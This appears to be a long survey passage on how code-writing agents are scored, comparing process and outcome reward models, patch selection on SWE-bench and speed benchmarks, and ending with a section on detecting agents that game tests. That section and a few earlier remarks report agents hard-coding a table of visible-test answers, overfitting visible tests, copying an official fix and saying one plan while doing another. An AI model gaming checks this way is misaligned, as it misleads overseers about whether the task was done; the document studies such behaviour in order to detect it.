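| GPT-4o-mini | Lowest-scoring only | 74.1 | 76.4 | 43.5 |
| CodePRM | Lowest-scoring only | 76.4 | 76.3 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | All at or below the threshold | 75.5 | 77.6 | 39.8 |
| CodePRM | All at or below the threshold | 77.2 | 76.3 | 48.2 |

CodePRM had a large lead only with the threshold rule on competition problems. When the agent rewrites several steps at once, an inaccurate scorer can cause it to replace good steps too.

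Zhang and colleagues argue that CodePRM is not a true process reward model, because it needs execution feedback and therefore cannot score an unfinished program. It resembles the ORPS critic more than the line-level models do, since CodePRM and the critic both evaluate reasoning after the code has run, using the results. Li and colleagues trained CodePRM on test results, whereas the ORPS critic relies on a prompt.

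### ORPS against trained process models

Yu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a separately trained process reward model is unnecessary. They built two such models from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that also wrote the programs. They trained PRM-GPT on 13,644 labels that GPT-4o gave to individual lines of reasoning. For PRM-Human, three of the researchers spent 12 hours each checking reasoning steps and kept 836 for training.

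Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.44 would mean that two people gave the same label 72% of the time. Even careful human readers therefore disagreed often about whether a step was good.

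Yu and colleagues then limited every method to the same number of model calls. In the versions with a trained process model, calls to that model replaced calls to the ORPS critic. The table gives Pass@1 for the Qwen model on LBPP with three call budgets and on CodeContests with 100 calls.

| Method | LBPP, 20 calls | LBPP, 50 calls | LBPP, 100 calls | CodeContests, 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
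| PRM-GPT | 44.4 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 4.9 |
| PRM-Human | 40.7 | 38.3 | 42.0 | 9.9 |
| Reflexion | 37.0 | 40.7 | 39.5 | 8.5 |
| LDB | 37.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 7.9 |
| REx | 43.2 | 53.7 | 54.3 | 13.3 |
| ORPS | 48.4 | 55.6 | 64.2 | 20.6 |

With 100 calls, ORPS solved about 36 more LBPP problems than PRM-Human, far too many to attribute to chance. ORPS beat both trained reward models, but they were weak examples of trained process supervision. The human-checked training set has only 836 labeled steps, about a thousandth of the 800,000 that Lightman and colleagues used in mathematics. With the batch size and two passes that Yu and colleagues report, training on this set takes only about 209 updates.

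Search guided by the process models also did not consistently beat a single chain-of-thought attempt by the same Qwen model, which solved 40.1% of LBPP. The search using PRM-GPT scored higher than this with 20 calls but lower with 50 and 100, and the search using PRM-Human was never more than two points higher. A useful scorer should make a search consistently better than a single attempt, so either these scorers were uninformative or the search method suited them badly.

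Many of the programs selected with the process reward models did not run. On CodeContests, only 17% of the final programs chosen with PRM-GPT and 23% of those chosen with PRM-Human compiled and executed, compared with 41% for ORPS. Running each candidate once and discarding those that crashed would have removed many of these failures without any critique. The CodeContests percentages suggest that the methods were tested on slightly different sets of problems, since the ORPS result matches 34 out of 165 and the process-model results match 8 and 16 out of 162, but this difference is too small to explain the gap in results.

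In CodePRM, Li and colleagues found that process models without execution feedback were no better than random, which is a plausible explanation for the poor results. Yu and colleagues tested a trained model that scored whole attempts after execution, but with it they solved only 37.0% of LBPP, compared with 59.9% for ORPS without training. However, they describe training labels only for lines of reasoning, which may not have prepared the model to interpret test results. Their experiments are good evidence for using execution, but they do not compare ORPS with a process model trained to use execution feedback well.

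Replacing the critic also removes its written advice from the next prompt, so the experiment changes more than the score. The same number of calls may also use different amounts of computation, because returning only a number takes less than writing a critique, and the budget does not count test runs. All the models in the study date from 2024, so it does not show how the comparison would come out for current ones.

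### ORPS against repair methods and best-of-N

The repair methods need no trained scorer, so comparing them with ORPS helps separate the value of execution from that of the ORPS critic. REx treats repair as a choice between improving promising programs and exploring others. With 50 calls on LBPP, it came within two points of ORPS and was far ahead of both trained process models. With 100 calls, REx barely improved, while ORPS gained almost nine points. The critique may have helped ORPS keep improving, but the two methods also search differently.

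The ORPS result with 100 calls needs some caution because it is higher than the 59.9% in the main experiment, where the search settings allow more than 500 calls. The difference is about seven problems, which could be random variation. It could also come from different tests, since Yu and colleagues do not state whether model-written or benchmark tests guided the searches with limited calls.

LDB is probably a weaker baseline in Yu and colleagues' comparison than it looks. On LBPP, it scored below a single chain-of-thought attempt for four of the five models, even though it had the benchmark's tests. On MBPP, it scored lower for all five. When Li and colleagues ran LDB with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on APPS and Codeforces problems, it matched or beat a single attempt in all 12 comparisons. Yu and colleagues' large lead over LDB may therefore be partly due to how they ran LDB.

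Best-of-N is harder to beat. The table shows ORPS's lead over best-of-N, in percentage points, when both use model-written tests. Yu and colleagues do not report these differences, which are calculated from their main results.

| Model | LBPP | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | +6.9 | +2.4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +6.8 | +2.5 | −6.2 |
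| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.0 | −6.1 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +3.7 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| Average | +3.3 | −0.1 | −2.9 |

ORPS leads best-of-N by about 3 points on the difficult LBPP problems, ties it on HumanEval and trails it by about 3 points on MBPP. The LBPP lead averages about five problems and comes from three of the five models. The experiments with the trained process models used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with which ORPS has one of its two largest leads on LBPP.

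On MBPP, ORPS also scored lower than a single chain-of-thought attempt with both Qwen models, at 76.7% against 79.0% for the smaller and 76.3% against 84.0% for the larger. A model that usually solves a problem on its first attempt has little to gain from a search, and a wrong test or critique can lead the search away from a correct program.

On LBPP with model-written tests, ORPS beat Reflexion by an average of 14.3 points, and best-of-N beat Reflexion by 11.0. Much of the gain over revising one program therefore comes from generating many independent programs. Yu and colleagues leave best-of-N out of their equal-call comparison, so it is unclear whether ORPS would keep its lead on LBPP if best-of-N used the critic's calls to write more programs.

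A developer with no labelled data can start with best-of-N and add critique and revision only if they improve results on hard tasks. Training a scorer is easier to justify for an agent that handles thousands of similar tasks, because the developer pays for the labels only once. The scorer should take execution results as input or rank programs that have already passed tests, since scorers given only the code have selected programs much less reliably.

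### Whether step labels are necessary

Process supervision seems to have an advantage in training because an outcome label does not identify which step of a failed solution was wrong. Lightman and colleagues tested this in mathematics by training scorers on the same solutions with different kinds of labels, using 1 to 200 solutions per problem. They generated as many step labels as they needed with a large process model. Scorers trained on step labels were better at choosing among 500 solutions at every amount of training data.

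Part of that advantage came from wrong outcome labels, because a simple answer check accepts faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Scorers did better when the large process model judged the whole solution instead. Good tests reduce this problem for code.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a learner can learn nearly as well from outcome labels as from step labels. The learner sees only the total reward for each attempt and looks for step rewards whose sums match those totals. If a step appears in many different attempts, the learner can separate its contribution from those of the other steps.

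For a set of possible reward functions 𝓡 and N labelled attempts, the error in estimating how well a new policy will perform is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|𝓡|/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy is a rule for choosing steps. C measures coverage, meaning how much more often the new policy takes any particular step in a given situation than the policy that produced the data. If the data rarely include an important step, C is large and the learner needs more attempts.

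Outcome labels may still be less efficient in practice despite this result. To keep the error in this bound fixed, N must grow with the cube of H. A tighter analysis might reduce the N required, but the polynomial factors that the theorem leaves out can still make a large difference in efficiency.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds such a difference. The proof constructs n generators that produce the same distribution of final outcomes but differ at one hidden step, so only step labels can distinguish them. Outcome labels therefore require more examples than step labels, by a factor that grows in proportion to n / ln n, which the paper puts at about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This is compatible with the theorem by Jia and colleagues, which allows polynomial differences. *The Deterministic Horizon* recommends step labels only when a developer can verify that the steps are not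 redundant.

Jia and colleagues also show that the kind of step label matters. Labels based on sampled completions estimate the chance of success after a step, often called its Q-value. The advantage is the difference that the step made:

advantage = expected result after the step − expected result before it

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success before a step and 60% after it. The step's advantage is −0.2, the change in that chance, even though its Q-value of 0.6 may look good. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage can serve as an optimal process reward, while rewarding Q-values can lead to a worse policy.

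These theorems concern how many labelled attempts a learner needs, so they do not settle whether ORPS needs a trained scorer. ORPS also avoids much of the difficulty of assigning credit, because every round ends with a program the agent can run. The published method scores each round on its own, but scoring each round against the previous one would give a rough estimate of progress.

### Two meanings of process supervision

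In AI safety, process supervision can also mean that overseers approve an agent's steps because the steps are acceptable in themselves. The aim is to avoid rewarding the agent for a good result that it reached by unwanted means. ORPS instead uses process rewards to find programs that perform better.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives an example where the two meanings lead to different rewards. An agent asked to fix a software bug finds the official fix on the internet and copies it. The tests pass, so an outcome reward gives full credit, but an overseer who approves steps would reject the copying.

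The ORPS formula cannot enforce such a rejection. Suppose the critic gives the copied fix a process reward of 0 and the tests give it an outcome reward of 1. With equal weights, its step score is 0.5. An honest but unfinished attempt with a process reward of 0.6 and an outcome reward of 0.3 scores 0.45, so the search ranks the copied fix higher. Enforcing the rejection would require a rule that removes any attempt with a forbidden step, regardless of its other scores.

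Training a process model does not necessarily provide this protection either. CodePRM labels a step by how well the resulting programs do on hidden tests, and FunPRM labels an unfinished program by how often its completions pass. Both methods judge steps by their outcomes, so they would label copying an answer as a good step if it reliably led to passing programs. The human labels in mathematics are closer to the safety meaning because people judged whether each step was sound, but a step can be sound without being permitted.

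Approving individual steps also has drawbacks. The overseer, whether a person or a trusted model, must understand each step well enough to judge it, and may reject an unfamiliar method that would have worked. An agent can use approval to decide which actions it may take and execution to compare the resulting programs. The overseer must then judge the agent's actions as well as its explanation of them, since a model can describe an acceptable plan and carry out a different one.

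## Scoring changes to real repositories

An agent that fixes a bug in an existing codebase usually has no test that defines a successful fix. It gets a bug report and a repository (all of a project's files) and returns a patch (a set of edits). The repository's own tests usually passed while the bug was there, so they can detect whether the patch breaks something else but not whether the bug is gone. The agent may also have to search, plan and edit several files before it has anything to run.

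SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for this work, contains 2,294 problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. *TDFlow* (2025) explains that the agent usually does not see the human-written tests used to judge its patch. Researchers often use a subset, either SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks, or SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks that developers vetted by hand. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 led the Verified subset in September 2026 with a score of 97.0%. Most experiments on scoring patches used much weaker models, so their comparisons between signals are more useful than their absolute scores.

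### One bug and three patches

In an invented example, a TypeScript calendar library has a function that counts the days between two dates. It subtracts one midnight from the other, divides by 24 hours and rounds down. A user in London reports that it returns 1 instead of 2 for 28 to 30 March 2026. The clocks went forward on 29 March, so only 47 hours separate the two midnights, and 47/24 is 1.96.

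The agent writes three patches. One rounds up, one rounds to the nearest whole number, and one steps through the calendar a day at a time. The table lists the checks from least to most compute required. The function's own tests use dates in June, and a test elsewhere in the repository uses dates in October.

| Version | Type check | Function's own tests | New test for the March bug | Full suite | Speed over 100 years |
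|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fast |
| Rounds up | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fast |
| Rounds to nearest | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fast |
| Counts day by day | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Slow |

Rounding up corrects the day count in March but makes it wrong in October, when the clocks go back. The period from 24 to 26 October lasts 49 hours, and 49/24 is 2.04, which rounds up to 3 instead of 2.

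### Compiler and type checks

A type checker would catch a patch that returned text where the rest of the library expects a number. But it accepts every version in the table, including the original, because it checks whether the types are consistent, not whether the arithmetic is right.

Agents often fail even a compiler check. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on C, C++ and TypeScript tasks. Of the attempts that produced a patch, 24–37% introduced a compiler error, depending on the model, and 30–74% of those still had one at the end. More than half of the repairs changed five lines or fewer, but in attempts that included a repair, repairs accounted for 15–27% of the generated text or of the time.

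Trellis checks code while the model is still writing it. It streams each edit to a modified compiler, which reports an error once nothing the model writes next could fix it. Trellis then goes back to an earlier point in the edit, such as the end of a statement, adds a comment warning about the error, and has the model continue from there. When more retries would probably not be worth it, Trellis passes the error message to the agent.

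It also tolerates some errors outside the edited code. An agent may use a new function in one file before defining it in another, and the project can't compile until then. Penalising every failed compilation would steer the search away from such changes.

The table gives results on 318 tasks, without and with Trellis. "Files compile" is the share of files in the patch that compile separately, and "tests passed" is the average share of a task's tests that pass. A task counts as resolved only if all its tests pass.

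| Model | Files compile | Project builds | Tests passed | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 84.4 → 94.9% | 66.2 → 73.5% | 61.2 → 68.0% | 11.2 → 12.6% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 88.4 → 93.9% | 71.6 → 75.1% | 65.8 → 68.9% | 21.6 → 21.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.3 → 98.9% | 77.8 → 79.5% | 73.4 → 75.4% | 31.3 → 32.6% |

The improvement shrinks from left to right, and the change in resolved tasks is not statistically significant for any model. A successful build of the whole project is weak evidence of a fix. Without Trellis, Gemma produced a successful build on 77.8% of tasks and resolved 31.3%. Since a failed build counts as unresolved, it resolved 40% of the tasks that built (31.3/77.8). The agent's own build would be somewhat less informative, because the C and C++ builds in the experiment included the hidden tests and so failed when a patch lacked a function those tests call.

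Compiler checks are therefore best used to filter out unusable patches. In a separate experiment with the smallest model, Du and colleagues compared error messages alone with error messages plus retries. Retries raised the share of files that compiled from 73.9% to 81.8%, but the share of tasks resolved was 12.5% without retries and 11.7% with them.

### Existing tests

Existing tests can take a long time to run. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) collects 498 speed improvements that experts made to nine Python libraries. On average, 54,000 existing tests cover the code changed in each improvement. The researchers allow an agent up to 30 minutes per step.

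Running fewer tests can also help resolve more issues. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) presents TestPrune, which selects a small set of existing tests relevant to the bug report. The paper tries it in Agentless, a fixed procedure that locates a bug, writes several patches and chooses one. Replacing the default tests with TestPrune's selection raised the share of resolved issues by 2.4–4.1%.

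In the calendar example, selecting tests only by the function's name would keep the June tests and drop the October one. An agent can run a small selection of tests while it revises and the full suite before it submits.

### Tests that reproduce the bug

A reproduction test turns the bug report into code that fails on the original program and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the calendar, it would set the time zone to London and expect a result of 2 for 28 to 30 March.

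Such a test is easy to get wrong. If it leaves out the time zone and the machine runs on Universal Time, which has no clock changes, the original program returns 2 and the test passes without reproducing the bug. If the agent thinks the count should include both end dates, the test expects 3 and rejects every correct patch. The agent can catch the missing time zone by running the test on the original code, but it would need a correct patch to reveal the wrong expected value.

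In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that both faults were common. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to explore a repository and write tests for a reported bug, then compared its tests with those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Agentless. Many tests from all three either passed on the original code or failed on the correct patch. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests were toxic, meaning that they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

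Despite these faults, agent-written tests have improved results in several studies. When *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* combined TestPrune's selection with reproduction tests from a generator called Otter, Agentless resolved 9.4–12.9% more issues than with its default tests. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes an agent that writes several reproduction tests and uses them to diagnose the bug as the program runs. The agent beat both comparison agents in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, its average lead was 8.0–8.9 percentage points. It cost $0.64 per issue there, against $0.52 and $0.40 for the other agents. The difference could have paid for more attempts by those agents. The agents also differ in more than their tests, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the tests.

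### Predicting whether a test is worth running

In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge a new unit test without running it. The model reads the source file, the existing tests and the new test. It predicts whether the new test will run successfully, whether it will execute lines that no other test reaches, and whether it will catch more mutants, which are small bugs deliberately added to the code.

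The best version, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged an F1 score of 0.69 on repositories it had not seen in training. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. On tests written by newer models for a separate set of projects, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.71. A larger, 22-billion-parameter model judged all the samples in under three hours, while building the projects and running the tests took several days.

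RM-RF predicted that 33% of GPT-5's tests would be useful, close to the true 36%, but its errors were much larger for some languages. It predicted 41% for Go, where the true share was 67%, and 27% for Java, where the true share was 7%. An agent could use the predictions to decide which tests to run first, but they are too inaccurate to replace running the tests.

RM-RF also works less well for bug fixes than for new tests of working code. Its labels come from running tests on the existing program, so a test that expected the program's wrong answer of 1 for the March dates would be labeled successful. A good reproduction test fails on that program, so the model would probably learn to mark it as broken.

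### The full suite

The full suite can catch damage far from the edit, such as the October error, but it is still a finite set of tests. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) cites two audits of SWE-bench that found that many accepted patches had benefited from leaked solutions or weak tests. Resolution rates fell by more than half once the auditors removed those cases. *SWE-RM* warns that tests from real projects are also often overly specific or even unrelated to the reported issue, so they may reject a good patch.

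### Judging steps that leave nothing to run

Tests can't measure some kinds of progress, such as finding the right file. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to judge each action, including searches, plans and edits. The judge reads the history so far and any test results, then gives a score and an explanation. The agent can run the repository's tests and write new ones, but it never sees the hidden tests.

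SWE-Search uses Monte Carlo tree search, with the judge's score as the value of each action. To the usual selection rule, it adds

a × e^(−b(d − 1)) − g × √d

where d is the depth in the tree and a, b and g are constants. The two terms encourage the agent to try varied approaches early and discourage it from following one branch too far. When the search returns to an earlier point, the agent also reads the judge's comments on what happened after it. Without these comments, it tended to repeat almost the same action.

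In one case, the agent edited the algebra library SymPy, ran tests that passed, and stopped. The judge gave the attempt a low score because the tests might have missed some cases. Given this feedback, the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then fixed the bug.

Across five models from 2024, the search raised the average share of SWE-bench Lite tasks resolved from 17.3% to 22.3%. Antoniades and colleagues report a 23% relative improvement, but they appear to have divided the gain by the new score. Dividing by the original score gives about 30%. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation, since each search could take up to 100 steps.

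The judge needed separate instructions for searching, planning and editing, because with a general prompt it gave low scores to actions that had found the right file. It was better at comparing finished patches. When a search had found a correct patch, choosing by the judge's scores picked it 73% of the time, and adding a debate between several copies of the model raised this to 84%. The debate helped every model except GPT-4o-mini.

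Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when a system can reliably check finished answers. Searches inside a repository often lack such a check, so they depend more on the judge. With GPT-4o, however, the system resolved 31.0% of tasks, and at least one of five attempts was correct on 34.0%, so choosing the final patch was not the main difficulty.

### Combining tests with a trained scorer

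Choosing the right patch matters more when an agent writes many. Jain and colleagues used a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model to generate 26 patches per task on SWE-bench Verified. They then compared two ways of choosing among them, tests and a trained scorer. The scorer is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the agent's whole history and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the patch is correct.

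Their hybrid method shortlists the patches the scorer rates highest and keeps those that pass the most existing tests. It ranks the rest by

score = number of new tests passed + P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The second term lies between 0 and 1, so it mainly breaks ties. A patch that passes 7 tests with a scorer value of 0.3 gets 7.3 and beats one that passes 6 with a value of 0.9, which gets 6.9. A low scorer value can outweigh better test results only by keeping a patch off the shortlist. ORPS instead uses equal weights, so the critic's score can outweigh a large difference in tests passed.

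| How the agent chooses a patch | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Scorer alone | 42.8% |
| Existing and new tests, without the scorer | 43.7% |
| Scorer and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Full hybrid, with tests from Agentless | 48.8% |
| Full hybrid, without the shortlist | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |
| Oracle | 64.4% |

Adding the agent-written tests to the scorer and existing tests raised the result by 3.6 points. This is more direct evidence of the agent-written tests' value than a comparison between whole agents, because the patches stayed the same. The hybrid achieved 55% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring, compared with about 30% for the tests or the scorer alone.

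Adding tests can help more than adding patches. Increasing the number of patches from 16 to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less.

The scorer relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. When Jain and colleagues trained it on the final patch alone, selection accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. The account is informative, but it can mislead. In one wrong attempt that was accepted, the scorer's attention was highest on passages where the agent said the fix worked.

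*SWE-RM*, published eight months after *R2E-Gym*, reports that a scorer can do well without running tests during selection. Using the scorer to choose among 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. Like other trained outcome models, the scorer still gets its training labels from test runs. Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes did worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single overrated patch can be chosen over a correct one.

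Good selection does not guarantee meaningful scores. In the same paper, two scorers improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but differed by 0.095 in AUC, the chance that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one. The scorer with the higher AUC was also about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores matched the actual share of correct attempts more closely. These differences would affect an agent that stops as soon as a patch scores above 0.9, but might not affect one that always submits its top candidate.

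### Correct patches that are still slow

The patch that counts day by day passes every correctness test in the example, but for a 100-year span it takes about 36,500 steps, whereas the other versions need one subtraction and one division. Detecting this slowdown requires a performance workload, a script that runs the code on a demanding input.

Ma and colleagues wrote a workload by hand for each SWE-fficiency task. They compare the agent's speedup with the expert's:

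speedup ratio = agent's speedup / expert's speedup

If the expert makes the code 5 times faster and the agent makes it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 1.2/5, or 0.24. A patch that fails the tests counts as no speedup (a factor of 1), so its ratio would be 1/5, or 0.20.

Chambon and colleagues cite a 2025 result from this benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct patches 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the expert speedup. The version of *SWE-fficiency* published at ICML in 2026 reports the same share of correct patches but a speedup ratio of 11.6%. The table shows how often patches from four 2025 models reached each result.

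| Model | Fails tests | Correct, slower than the original | Correct, faster than the original only | Correct, faster than the expert | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% | 0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 4% | 32% | 46% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 44% | 33% | 0.116 |

GPT-5.2 beat the expert on about half of the tasks but has a ratio of only 0.148. The reason is that the benchmark uses the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the lowest results. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks and fails one where the expert made the code 1,000 times faster. Its score would be

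498 / (497 × 1 + 1/0.001) ≈ 0.33

The low overall ratio mostly reflects missed chances for very large speedups, so it does not mean that a typical patch captures only that share of the possible speedup. Sonnet 4.5 produced correct, faster code on about three-quarters of the tasks.

Later models have narrowed the gap. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* (2026) listed MiniMax M3 at 0.348 in June 2026. GSO is a benchmark of 102 similar tasks, and an agent succeeds on a task if its patch is correct and achieves at least 95% of the human speedup (Epoch AI). GSO (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. Stanford AIMS Lab lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44% and GPT-5.5 at 40%. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* cautions that unstable timings and each benchmark's scoring rules can affect such results.

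Ma and colleagues found that agents often optimised the wrong part of the code. More than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. Agents also tended to add caches and special cases rather than make deeper changes, and sometimes fitted the patch to the exact workload. One agent made a data-processing function return its input unchanged, which was fast but wrong for other uses.

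An agent that has to write its own workload may also write one that fails to detect a real improvement. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote workloads with the expert's patch in view, 47% of them showed no significant speedup from that patch. A reward based on such a workload would give the expert's patch no credit.

Without an expert patch to compare against, the agent also can't tell how much faster the code could be. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, agents that fell short of the expert typically stopped after 30 to 50 actions, although they could take 100. Many had found one measurable improvement and submitted it.

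## Detecting an agent that satisfies the score but not the task

When a program scores well but does not do the task, the cause may be a faulty test, a gap in the tests or a deliberate trick. All three can occur in the earlier task of adding the odd elements in even positions. The program that never checks for odd numbers passed both visible tests, so it had overfitted to them.

Suppose the visible tests also include the faulty one from the CodeT example, which expects 7 for [4, 1, 3] instead of 3. One agent decides it misread the task and removes its check for odd numbers, so it has followed a wrong test in good faith. Another keeps the check but adds a line that returns 7 only for that list. If its instructions forbid special cases, it has deliberately exploited the scoring.

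The overfitted program and the one written in good faith are identical, so a developer can tell them apart only by their history. That requires a log of every version of the program, the feedback the agent received before each revision, the agent's reasoning and any changes to the test files.

| Failure | Signs in the log | Hidden test results |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong test | A better program in an earlier round, then a revision straight after one failed test, with reasoning that reinterprets the task | Get worse between rounds |
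| Overfitting to visible tests | No suspicious edit, but code that handles each tested case separately | Stay well below the visible results |
| Exploiting the scoring | Code that looks for particular test inputs, or changes to the tests or scorer | Collapse, or fail to rise when the visible score jumps |

### Following a wrong test in good faith

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), a paper on training models to revise code, measured how models respond to wrong tests. The researchers made 184 problems by taking competition problems with four visible tests each and swapping the expected outputs of two of the tests. After each attempt, the model saw one visible test that its program had failed. The researchers graded every version with correct hidden tests. Half of the visible tests were wrong, so no correct program could pass them all, although the paper describes this as a setting where most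 tests are right.

The table gives the percentage of programs that passed the hidden tests.

| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 |

Every model performed worse at the end than at the start. GPT-5's performance rose and fell because it often changed its program to fit a wrong test, then changed it back when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept getting worse, although it improved with each revision when the tests were correct.

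Chen and colleagues collected the models' revisions that newly passed a wrong test and also passed the correct visible tests. GPT-5 sorted these revisions by type of change, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, 40–70% of the revisions solved a different problem from the one in the description. Others added logic that looked general but existed only to fit the wrong test. Most models seldom hard-coded an answer.

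In one programming problem, a shopper can steal one item for each second the cashier spends on another. A faulty test expected a bill of 0 for three items that take no time to process, although the shopper can steal nothing and owes 111. The model revised its program to let the shopper skip the checkout, so the new version returns 0 for every input. A reviewer searching for suspicious constants would miss this error, but comparing the code with the previous version would reveal it.

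An agent can reduce this risk by checking whether a failing test is correct before rewriting a program that passes the others. For example, a separate model call could work out the expected output from the task description, without access to the program or the test's answer. Models often get expected outputs wrong, so a mismatch between the two answers should only mark the test as doubtful.

Training can also make models more resistant to wrong tests. Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen3 8B to revise code using ordinary feedback, and the number of revisions that fitted wrong tests rose from 229 to 855. Hard-coding accounted for 435 of the 855, so the finding that hard-coding is rare does not hold for every model. When they added wrong test results to the training data, the total fell to 85.

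The training lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench, which had no deliberately wrong tests, only slightly, from 38.0% to 37.4%. On the 184 altered problems, the share of wrong tests the model followed fell from 15.4% to 2.1%, but the share of correct tests it followed also fell, from 65.3% to 51.5%. On problems that the original model could often solve, the trained model followed correct feedback about as often as before. The same training helped R1-Distill 8B less, cutting such revisions from 196 to 119.

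An agent with fixed weights cannot be trained this way, but its developer can still test it by swapping two expected outputs. If the agent then abandons correct programs, it needs closer supervision wherever tests are unreliable.

### Passing the visible tests without building the system

Overfitting is harder to notice because the agent may never have written a better program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured it on 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately. The hidden tests combine the same features, as users would, without adding new requirements. The researchers define the gap as

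Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In one run, an agent wrote a database with separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. When a query combined these features, the grouping code could not find the columns that the join had created.

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores were little help in identifying which systems worked. Hidden scores varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden scores. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43–48 points under all three search methods in the study.

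The gap also increased with the size of the task. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points (the abstract gives 28). This trend describes the worst runs, and the typical gap may grow more slowly. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues compared a tree search, a single chain of revisions and a chain that keeps the best version so far. The gap between the visible and hidden scores persisted under all three, and the largest gaps often grew as the search went on. No method was consistently safest. Keeping the best version gave OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex, its largest gap, while the tree search gave the open-source agent OpenCode its largest. The gap can grow even while the program improves, if the visible score rises faster than the hidden one.

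A program can score higher on visible tests than on hidden ones because the two sets cover different things, without any attempt to game them. Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had used a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, not SpecBench's visible tests, yet it passed more of the visible tests (97.8%) than the hidden ones (83.3%). It handled most valid programs correctly but accepted invalid ones that it should have rejected, which the standard suite had never tested for.

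Some hidden tests are also harder to satisfy. When the researchers added tests that combined features to the visible set, the gap between visible and hidden scores on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agents could do the work once they had the feedback. But the gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. The gap is good evidence that the visible score is too high, but it doesn't explain why. The researchers inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits and many systems whose features did not work together.

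### Exploiting the scoring

In one of those rare exploits, on the C compiler task, Codex worked out the answers to the visible tests in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher.

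Fixed weights and running the code did not prevent this, although Yu and colleagues claim that ORPS prevents reward hacking. A jump from 53% to 97% with much less code would have been a good reason to inspect the new version.

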